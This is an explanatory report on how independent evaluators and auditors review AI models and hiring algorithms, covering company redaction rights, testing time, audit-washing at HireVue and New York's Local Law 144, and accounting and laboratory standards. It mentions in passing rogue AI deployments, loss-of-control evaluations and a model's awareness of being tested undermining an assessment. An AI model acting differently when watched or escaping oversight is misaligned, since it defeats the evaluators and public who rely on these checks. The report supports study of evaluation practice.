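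| Misalignment review, October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Veto publication, and redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions, but minor edits after Anthropic's feedback |
| AI research speed at Anthropic, November (METR) | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, although its terms gave METR more freedom to describe what was missing. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of independence. The November team had seen far more secret data, so Anthropic had much more to remove.

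METR's newer terms, which it applied in November, give it the right to disclose whether the company made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, published the same day, METR said that the text described every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know that they still have to take much of the case for faster progress at Anthropic on trust.

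### How much time and access do evaluators get?

The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Both periods were well short of the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as the appropriate minimum for most model evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

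The latest comparison across companies dates from November 2025. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and relies partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access for an outside tester before release | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | After company review, or freely for independent tests of the released model |
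| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Company staff wrote internal reports from the testers' material |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | After company review |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Freely after release |

The comparison has no information on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less. The table gives each company's maximum, so other testers may have had much less time.

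xAI gave the longest access but did not name its testers, and neither did Google DeepMind. The public can learn little from five weeks of testing by unnamed people whose findings it can't read. The British institute's three days with Opus 4.6 at least produced published results with a stated scope.

Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack time to design new tests, build tools for the model or repeat tests that failed. The short time matters most when evaluators find nothing, because they may have missed weaknesses that are less obvious.

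More time has drawbacks too. The developer needs staff to support the evaluators and may have to delay a release. The model can also change during a month of testing, leaving the evaluators with results for a version that nobody will use.

The depth of evaluators' access matters as much as the time they have. Charnock and colleagues call access "black-box" if evaluators can only send requests and read the outputs, which may include the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings or train it on their own data, and "white-box" access gives them full use of its internals. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. That is generous by the standards of the field, but it is still black-box access in this classification.

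Evaluators can sometimes get more access by writing down what is missing. OpenAI first planned two days on its premises for the Hugging Face investigation. After the team raised questions and noted gaps in its data, OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days. METR believed the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

### Why companies want review and evaluators accept it

Some secrecy protects the public, because an evaluator may know how to get past a model's safeguards, and an attacker could use those details if they leaked. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding information, with computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive topics. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another,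 but they think companies can manage most of these risks with ordinary precautions such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and logs of who opened which files.

The conflict is harder when commercial secrets also matter for safety. Anthropic said its redactions from the November assessment were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidence of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research might well help competitors, but the public also needs it to judge whether progress is becoming dangerous. Even if Anthropic redacted only what competitors could use, METR's readers could not see that evidence.

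Evaluators let developers review their reports because they would otherwise see much less. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures, and it thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence. It also wanted to try ways of working with companies before adding the friction of formal oversight.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This lowers the risk of leaks but probably also means fewer colleagues can check the work.

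In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR therefore has much more to base its judgements on, but does not fully control what it publishes.

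### Payment and dependence on future access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some decline. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) advocates fair compensation for evaluators, as in larger and more established industries. Paying them would let groups without wealthy donors do this work. A fixed fee gives evaluators no direct reason to reach a particular conclusion, but they may still want the company to hire them again.

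METR takes no payment for its assessments. It gets most of its funding from donations and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It once accepted donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, and Barnes, who works there, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

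METR accepts free use of the companies' models. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth, which is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR reported raising in the six months to August 2026. METR could probably pay for public models if a company stopped providing them free, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records from a company that refused to work with it.

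METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims. Readers know the pressure favoured milder wording, but they can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

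METR can avoid the pressure by testing public models without the developer's help. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks each of METR's model evaluations as either a partnership or one with no company involvement. Of the 15 listed, 12 were partnerships, including all the evaluations of American models. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

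### What a reader needs to know

Readers need to know whether the company could block publication or remove text, for what reasons, and whether it did. "Anthropic could veto this review and made no redactions" is more informative than "independent review". If the company redacted anything, readers also need to know whether any conclusion depended on the missing evidence.

The reader should also know who chose the questions, which version of the model the evaluators used, what access they had and for how many days. These facts show what the evaluators could have found. Payments, free computing power and plans for further work matter too, because the evaluators could lose them by displeasing the company.

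A company often has a reason to remove an alarming sentence from a report but little reason to remove a reassuring one. Company influence is therefore less reason to doubt an alarming finding that survives company review, such as METR's statement that small rogue deployments were plausible, than a finding of low risk published under the same terms. Evaluators may have the opposite bias if alarming findings attract attention and donations, so readers of an alarming report should also ask who funds the evaluator.

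## When does a claim become overclaiming or audit-washing?

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion stronger than the evidence supports. Even an evaluator with full control over a report can overclaim, for example by calling a model safe after testing one kind of attack. A developer overclaims by presenting a fair but limited report as a general endorsement, and a journalist or official does so by repeating a finding without its conditions. Evaluators can correct their own wording, but they have little power over how a company or newspaper presents their findings.

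Audit-washing means using a weak, narrow or misdescribed audit to make a system look accountable or safe. A company can do this without saying anything false, for example by commissioning an audit of its least controversial product, reporting the results accurately, and leaving the public thinking that someone has checked its other products. Overclaiming can also happen without audit-washing, for instance when a researcher with no stake in a product misjudges the evidence.

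### Undefined audits and false assurance

Goodman and Tréhu described the problem in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), starting from the lack of a settled definition of an AI audit. An auditor might run tests on a company's data or only read its documents, and could call either one an audit. Without a common standard, the company can also choose what the auditor measures it against. This falsely reassures the public, because people assume an AI audit is as strict as a financial audit.

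According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*, Goodman and Tréhu considered poor audits "at best meaningless" and thought they could at worst deflect attention from harms or even excuse them. They still thought audits could partly remedy the opacity of AI systems if auditors worked to common standards and examined systems at each stage of development and use.

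*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies can misuse good audits too. It cites Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Even if true, the claim did not answer the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected images of people's faces. A hurried reader might also have thought that the ACLU endorsed the product.

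*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) discusses "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or model that gives the most flattering result. Suppose a biased tool looks fair in 10% of samples. An auditor who tries ten independent samples has a 65% chance of finding at least one in which the tool looks fair. The auditor could then report only that sample, and every number in the report would be accurate.

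### What ORCAA examined and what HireVue announced

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and assess job applicants. Critics had objected for years to its analysis of applicants' faces. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of the software.

That use was a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored applicants' webcam answers and game performance in eight areas, such as problem solving and adaptability. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

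ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that the auditors interviewed HireVue staff and outsiders, including groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants, about how the software might fail them. They also read HireVue's documents on testing. They did not independently analyse its data or directly evaluate its models, according to policy researcher Alex Engler's Brookings paper, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*.

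HireVue published the results on 12 January 2021 in a press release (HireVue, 2021) and a blog post, *Industry leadership*, by its chief data scientist (Zuloaga, 2021).

| ORCAA's report | HireVue's press release | Zuloaga's post |
|---|---|---|
| "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" | "The HireVue assessments work as advertised" |
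| The use case is "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business | "a representative use case" | "a representative pre-built assessment" |
| "This was not a comprehensive audit" | No such statement | No such statement |

In ORCAA's sentence, "the assessments" meant the ready-made ones it had studied. By adding its own name, HireVue made the sentence seem to cover all its assessments, including the custom ones ORCAA had left out. The press release at least put the added word in brackets, while Zuloaga quoted it as if ORCAA had written it. Both texts did mention that the audit concerned early-career hiring, so a careful reader could have worked out the limit.

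The word "representative" is harder to defend. Zuloaga may have meant that the assessment was typical of HireVue's ready-made ones, which ORCAA did not deny. But most readers would think the result also applied to HireVue's other products, and ORCAA had warned against that inference.

Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing". He had to agree not to share the report before he could download it. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of an algorithm-monitoring company, said HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue replied that it had made the report public and that its press release had specified the scenario.

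The two sides also disagreed about who had wanted such a narrow audit. Zuloaga said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case, while Engler read the report as showing that ORCAA had proposed something more holistic. The report mentions only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case. O'Neil declined to comment.

SHRM's trade article *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* repeated the word "representative", but it did better than the company by also stating that the audit was not comprehensive.

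ORCAA's own wording was partly at fault. A main finding was that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies with the major legal fair-hiring standard" on race, ethnicity, gender and age. ORCAA had studied one use case, largely through documents and interviews, so it had little basis for a statement about every assessment. It could have written that HireVue's documented procedure requires a test against that standard before release. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word about which fixes the company had made, although ORCAA disclosed this.

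The questions ORCAA chose also limited the audit. It considered whether the software's scores matched those trained human reviewers would have given, and whether they met fair-hiring standards. Neither shows that a high score predicts good work. Software that scored applicants at random would treat all groups about equally but be useless to an employer. Raji and colleagues note that critics have faulted HireVue, Twitter and Facebook for focusing on fairness while diverting attention from harder questions, such as whether the product works.

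### Required ratios without a pass mark

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit every year. For each race and sex, the auditor reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

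Local Law 144 doesn't say which ratios are acceptable, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. US regulators have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but the law doesn't adopt it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The researchers did not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Some employers might have no such tool, or might have put the audit somewhere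 hard to find.

Wright and colleagues call this state of knowledge "null compliance". They found published audits from about 5% of employers but could not estimate how many employers had broken the law. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

Officials were not much better at detecting breaches. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's auditors identified 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

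Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of these included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. They also report that 96% of the 386 ratios in the 13 distinct reports Wright and colleagues had collected were above 0.8. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios. A report in the smaller collection had about 30 ratios on average. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, then 71% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 96% of its ratios met the four-fifths rule, while a critic could truthfully object that most of its reports showed a possible violation.

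### What the published ratios leave out

In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced only 45 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.64. If it advanced all 40, the ratio is 1.21. In general, if a group has a known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's selection rate must lie in this range:

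s / (a + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Using these bounds, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They thought it unlikely that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. Even under this milder assumption, the missing data could change the interpretation of many audits.

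About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of actual applicants, and in at least one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually look fair even if the real tool is biased. Audits of scoring tools compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, that comparison can miss a large gap between groups in who gets interviewed.

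Even so, auditors and vendors announced verdicts. One dashboard showed every result in green, meaning "clear", although the audit relied entirely on test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

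Journalists overclaimed too. When the law took effect, one news outlet reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law only required them to publish numbers. The lack of a pass mark probably made all these errors easier to make, because applicants can't tell from a table of ratios whether to worry, and people wanted an answer.

### How conditions disappear in a summary

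The same thing happens to findings about frontier models. *OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), the 8 August issue of TLDR AI, a newsletter that advertises 920,000 readers, summarised METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in three sentences. It reported that METR had "determined" that GPT-5 lacked the capabilities needed to pose catastrophic risk, "by a large margin".

The newsletter's summary was broadly right but left out what the finding depended on. METR describes the subject of the evaluation as "catastrophic loss of control", which is narrower than "catastrophic risk", a term that would normally include, for example, helping someone to start a pandemic. The newsletter also omitted that METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to its questionnaire. Readers therefore could not tell what new information should make them doubt the result, such as learning that one of OpenAI's answers was incorrect.

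Lack of space only partly excuses the newsletter for leaving out the condition. It could have written "METR judged GPT-5 very unlikely to cause a catastrophic loss of control, relying partly on OpenAI's answers", which is slightly shorter than the sentence it published. A daily newsletter has little time to study a report that it estimated would take 44 minutes to read, but evaluators can help by writing a short summary that includes the main condition.

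Retelling can also make a finding sound more alarming. In a 2026 podcast introduction, for example, Wiblin dropped "plausibly" from METR's statement about rogue deployments.

Time horizons are especially easy to misread, because METR expresses them in hours and everyone already knows what an hour of work is. In January 2026, one of the main authors of METR's time-horizon paper published a list of misinterpretations. Besides the common mistake of thinking that the horizon is how long a model can work alone, the list covers several errors:

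- **Treating the number as precise.** METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little sense in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.
- **Applying it to other kinds of work.** Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and using it were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes.
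- **Delegating everything shorter.** A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% success is not ready to take over all tasks under four hours, since some are worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- **Equating a doubled horizon with doubled automation.** A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.
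- **Counting the 80% horizon as separate evidence.** METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so better performance on very hard tasks can lower the 80% figure.

The list also explains why nobody should quote a 99% horizon from this data. Measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, the same number needed to rule out a 1% failure rate under the rule of three. If even 2% of the tasks were faulty, a perfect model could appear never to reach 99%.

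The author still stood by the paper's main results, which were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the forecast that extended it. This suggests that quoting a time horizon to describe growth over several years uses the measure as intended, while quoting it to claim that one company has narrowly overtaken another usually doesn't.

Some coverage gets this right. eWeek's three-minute story on GPT-5.6 Sol kept METR's conflicting estimates and said the evaluation "does not establish" that the model can reliably do 270 hours of human work, which readers might otherwise have concluded from the largest estimate. The story appeared a month after the evaluation, so its writers had more time than those of a daily newsletter.

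### Claiming too little

Underclaiming means stating a conclusion weaker than the evidence supports. In the worst case, the evaluator hedges so broadly that no result could contradict the claim. "The model may pose risks in some circumstances" is true of every model anyone has tested, so it doesn't help readers tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

ORCAA's report contains an example, though it also overclaimed. It listed "areas of concern" but told readers not to interpret them as "looming risks" or as failures to meet a widely agreed standard. This was partly reasonable, since few standards existed. But ORCAA gave readers no other way to tell a serious concern from a minor one.

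A cautious claim can still be informative. Wright and colleagues declined to accuse employers of breaking the law, but they published the number of audits they found and the possible reasons for the missing ones. Another team could repeat the search to check the number, and a regulator with the power to demand records could find out which reasons were true.

Evaluators can test a sentence by naming a result that would have made them write something else. If they can't name one, the sentence is too vague to be a finding. Vague wording may protect evaluators from being wrong, but it also lets readers draw their own conclusions. A worried reader may take "we cannot rule out serious harm" as a warning, while a company may point out that the evaluator found nothing.

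### When an imperfect audit is worth having

The best defence of a limited audit is that it can find real faults. HireVue set aside about 5% of video answers for human scoring because they contained too little for the software to assess. Analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit showed that the rate of set-aside answers differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue changed the software to score these answers, and the gap in the rate closed.

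It is less clear whether the change helped the applicants. It made the groups equally likely to get a human reviewer, but that doesn't mean the software scored short answers fairly. HireVue reported checking that its training data contained enough short answers, and ORCAA did not validate the fix. The audit still found a difference worth investigating.

Imperfect audits can also build skill. Engler conceded in the Brookings paper that they can help small vendors without in-house experts. He also conceded that even the HireVue audit created slightly more transparency than a purely private review. ORCAA gave HireVue credit for volunteering, since most companies commission no independent audit.

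But a limited audit should sometimes be compared with a more thorough one rather than with no audit at all. Around the same time, researchers from Northeastern University audited Pymetrics, another hiring-software company. They examined seven models, some chosen at random, along with the company's source code and data. They kept the right to report publicly and received their funding before they had results. Their audit had limits too, since they did not publish bias statistics for the finished models, but it shows that a company could have got much closer scrutiny at the time. Engler thought that under clear standards, HireVue's audit might count only as a "case study or review".

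The defence therefore works if a first audit leads to repairs and the company repeats the audit's limits when it advertises the result. It fails if the company uses the audit to avoid closer scrutiny. The public might then be better off without the audit, because people would at least know that nobody had checked.

### Who pays for a misleading claim?

Companies can face complaints over what they say about their AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue a year before the company announced that it would stop using facial analysis. EPIC alleged that HireVue had deceptively claimed not to use facial recognition (EPIC, 2021). HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because advances in language analysis had left the feature with little to add.

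New York's law penalises missing audits but not bad ratios or exaggerated summaries. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Discrimination cases can cost an employer much more, and a published audit with a low ratio might help someone bring one, so an employer with poor results may find it cheaper not to publish them. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers most often turn her away because their company would lose "plausible deniability" if she found a problem it couldn't fix.

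Auditors risk even less. Engler notes that accountants can be liable if their negligence enables financial fraud, but auditors of algorithms had no such liability when he wrote in 2021. If an auditor cleared a company's software and applicants later won a discrimination case over it, the auditor would owe nothing unless its contract said otherwise.

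## What do auditors and test laboratories say when no standard exists?

Accountants and test laboratories can work without a standard that sets the scope of their work, but they have to report what they found without giving a verdict. Accountants also follow detailed rules about what they may write, and they can be liable for negligent audits. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and healthcare, and found that nearly all had specific standards that set an audit's scope. For example, organic food inspectors work to a federal standard.

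### What counts as a suitable criterion

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, such as greenhouse gas emissions or compliance with a law. In this work, an accountant gathers enough evidence to give a conclusion that should increase other people's confidence in a claim.

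The accountant needs criteria, which are benchmarks for measuring or evaluating the subject. Before accepting the job, the accountant must judge whether the criteria have five characteristics. AI developers' capability thresholds do poorly on several of them.

| Characteristic | What it requires | How capability thresholds compare |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make decisions | Usually good, since officials want to know if a model could help attackers |
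| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Incomplete for judging a release, because they leave out access and safeguards |
| Reliability | Different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | Weak where they depend on words such as "meaningful" or "severe" |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Doubtful, because the developer writes and can revise them |
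| Understandability | Readers can understand the result | Mixed, because readers may understand the same words differently |

The IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria, but it lets accountants use criteria designed for a single job as long as the report doesn't mislead its readers. METR's tenfold speedup comes closer to meeting these requirements than most company thresholds because it is more precise, although nobody has a reliable way to measure such a speedup.

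An accountant who finds the criteria unsuitable must refuse to do the work as an assurance engagement, unless a law requires it. An accountant who does the work because of such a law still can't claim to have followed the standard. Another option is to give assurance on only one aspect that does have suitable criteria, and to make clear that the report doesn't cover the rest. For example, no accountant could currently give assurance that a model poses an acceptable biological risk, but one might be able to confirm that a developer ran every test it promised in its published policy.

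### Two strengths of conclusion

Accountants offer assurance at two levels. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. They then state the conclusion positively, for example, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with [the named law]." A matter is material if it could reasonably influence readers' decisions.

For limited assurance, accountants do less work than for reasonable assurance and accept a higher risk of being wrong. They may rely more on interviews and trends in the data, and less on testing the company's controls. They write that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company broke the law. They must warn in the report that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. They usually describe their work in more detail, because readers can't interpret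 "nothing has come to our attention" without knowing how thoroughly the accountants looked.

A red team that writes "we found no universal jailbreak" is using wording similar to a limited assurance conclusion, but even limited assurance requires suitable criteria and must increase readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Kaur calculates that after one failed red-team campaign, similar teams could still have a success rate of up to 95%. Without other evidence that the team would have found a weakness if one existed, the result probably doesn't meet that requirement. The IAASB adds that when a wrong conclusion could have very serious consequences, only reasonable assurance may be meaningful.

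Accountants who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance also may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. An AI evaluator might be tempted to do the same when a test fails. Under a similar rule, an evaluator who set out to show that a model was below a threshold could not simply report instead that "we saw no sign that it had crossed".

METR's questions to OpenAI also have a counterpart in accounting. Accountants ask a company to confirm in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows about. They must then consider whether its statements are reasonable and consistent with the other evidence. METR could check only a few of OpenAI's answers this way.

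### Reporting findings without an opinion

Accountants can also do work without giving a conclusion, under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020). They agree on a list of procedures with the client, carry them out, and report the findings, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions.

The IAASB gives the example of an accountant checking whether an organisation followed its purchasing rules. The accountant lists every contract worth more than $25,000, checks whether at least three approved contractors bid for it, and compares the agreed price with the amount paid. If two contracts had only two bidders, the accountant would report that fact without saying whether the organisation managed its purchasing well.

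The report must tell readers that:

- the accountant gives no opinion or assurance
- the accountant makes no claim that the procedures were the right ones
- additional procedures might have revealed other matters
- the report may not be suitable for other purposes.

The IAASB also lists wording that may mislead readers. "We certify" and "we verify" imply a conclusion, and people interpret "significant" differently. "Test" and "evaluate" can also be too imprecise if the accountant doesn't explain what the work involved. Reports on AI models often use such words. OpenAI found no "significant increase" in risk from GPT-4.5, and the British and American institutes put Kimi K3 "significantly below" the strongest models.

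Agreed-upon procedures are the accountants' form of report closest to a capability test without a pass mark. In both, someone chooses the tasks in advance and records what happened, and nobody has decided which results are acceptable. AISI could report in this form that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. If a government later decided that two successes in ten was too many, it could apply that rule to the published result without repeating the test.

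The match isn't exact, because the IAASB expects different accountants who follow the same procedures to get equivalent findings, and AI models behave partly at random. If Mythos Preview's true success rate were 30%, a second team that ran the same ten attempts would have only a 27% chance of getting exactly three successes. The second team could instead rescore the records of the original attempts, which should give the same result.

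Agreed-upon procedures also suit automated benchmarks better than expert red-teaming. A good red-teamer changes approach after each refusal, so a fixed list of steps would exclude much of the skill that makes the exercise useful. The evaluator could still report the team's expertise, hours and access, but another team would not be expected to find the same weaknesses.

Accountants must refuse the work if they know the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose, for example because the client chose them to bias readers. An AI evaluator following this rule would turn down a developer that wanted to publish only the dangerous-capability tests on which its model scored low.

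New York's audits of hiring software resemble agreed-upon procedures, because auditors report ratios and the law sets no pass mark. But the law's term for this work is "audit", which the IAASB lists as potentially misleading. The auditor who announced that tools had "passed" also gave a kind of conclusion that accountants must leave out of agreed-upon procedures reports.

### When evidence is missing

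Auditors of company accounts work to agreed criteria, because accounting rules set out how to prepare the accounts. They may still find the accounts are wrong, or fail to get enough evidence to decide. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, specifies what auditors must write in either case. This version applies to accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

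| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair "except for" the stated matter | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

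A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to specific parts of the accounts, affects a substantial proportion of them, or is fundamental to understanding them. A company that can't document one small warehouse's stock might get a qualified opinion. If it lost most of its sales records, the auditor would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 resembles an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, because the model's awareness of being tested could have affected any of the results. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report because, as the IAASA explains, this would contradict the disclaimer. AI evaluators could likewise report individual findings after a disclaimer, without calling any part of the model's behaviour safe.

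Auditors also have a procedure for when a company restricts their work. If the company imposes a serious limit after the audit has begun, the auditor asks the company to remove it. If the company refuses, the auditor normally tells the company's board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and pervasive errors could go undetected as a result, the auditor must withdraw if possible and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

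AI evaluators have less leverage than auditors, because a company that must publish audited accounts needs its auditor, while an AI developer can often release a model without an outside evaluator.

### How laboratories decide what passes

Test laboratories around the world follow the standard ISO/IEC 17025. ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, says in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) that a laboratory needs a specification and a decision rule before it can say that an item passes. A specification might be the maximum permitted amount of a toxin. The decision rule states how to allow for measurement uncertainty, and ILAC expects the laboratory and customer to agree on the rule before the measurement.

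Suppose the limit is 100 units, the uncertainty is plus or minus 4, and the laboratory measures 98. The verdict depends on the decision rule:

- **Simple acceptance.** Anything below 100 passes, so 98 passes. An item that measures exactly 100 would also pass, although it has about a 50% chance of being over the limit.
- **Guard band.** The laboratory subtracts a safety margin from the limit. With a margin of 4, only results up to 96 pass, so 98 fails.
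- **Four possible verdicts.** A result between 96 and 100 is a "conditional pass", so 98 is neither a clear pass nor a fail.

The choice of rule also depends on who should be protected from mistakes. The World Anti-Doping Agency protects athletes from false accusations by adding a guard band to the limit. The guard band is 1.645 times the standard uncertainty, which would be 2 in this example, so a result would count as a violation only above about 103.3.

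For dangerous AI capabilities, a regulator would probably want the guard band to protect the public. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza task, one point short of Anthropic's rule-in threshold, so a two-point guard band would have counted that score as meeting the threshold. Someone has to choose the margin before the test, or a developer could pick whichever rule gives the result it prefers.

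Without a specification, a laboratory can report a measurement but can't declare a pass or fail. It includes the measurement's uncertainty when that matters to how people use the result. ANSI, a US standards organisation, explains that authorised staff must release any interpretation the laboratory adds. The report must identify the interpretation as an opinion.

AI evaluators can follow most of this practice, but they can't yet measure all the uncertainty. A confidence interval around three successes in ten attempts covers chance variation, but not how much better the model might do with other prompts or tools. For example, readers couldn't have predicted from an ordinary confidence interval how much a better scaffold would raise GPT-4 Turbo's first score on buffer overflow flaws.

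### What a security certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as routers and operating systems. More than 30 countries recognise its certificates. The vendor describes the product and its security claims in a document, an accredited laboratory checks them, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work.

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, explains that each certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. The certificate doesn't cover features the vendor left outside the evaluation, or the next software update, and it doesn't mean the product has no vulnerabilities.

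Patel, who used to evaluate products at an accredited laboratory, says a buyer who hears that a product had a "vulnerability analysis" may imagine skilled attackers spending weeks trying to break it. For many products, the laboratory only searches public sources for known flaws and tests whether someone with limited time and standard equipment could exploit them. Researchers defeated one certified device for entering PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside.

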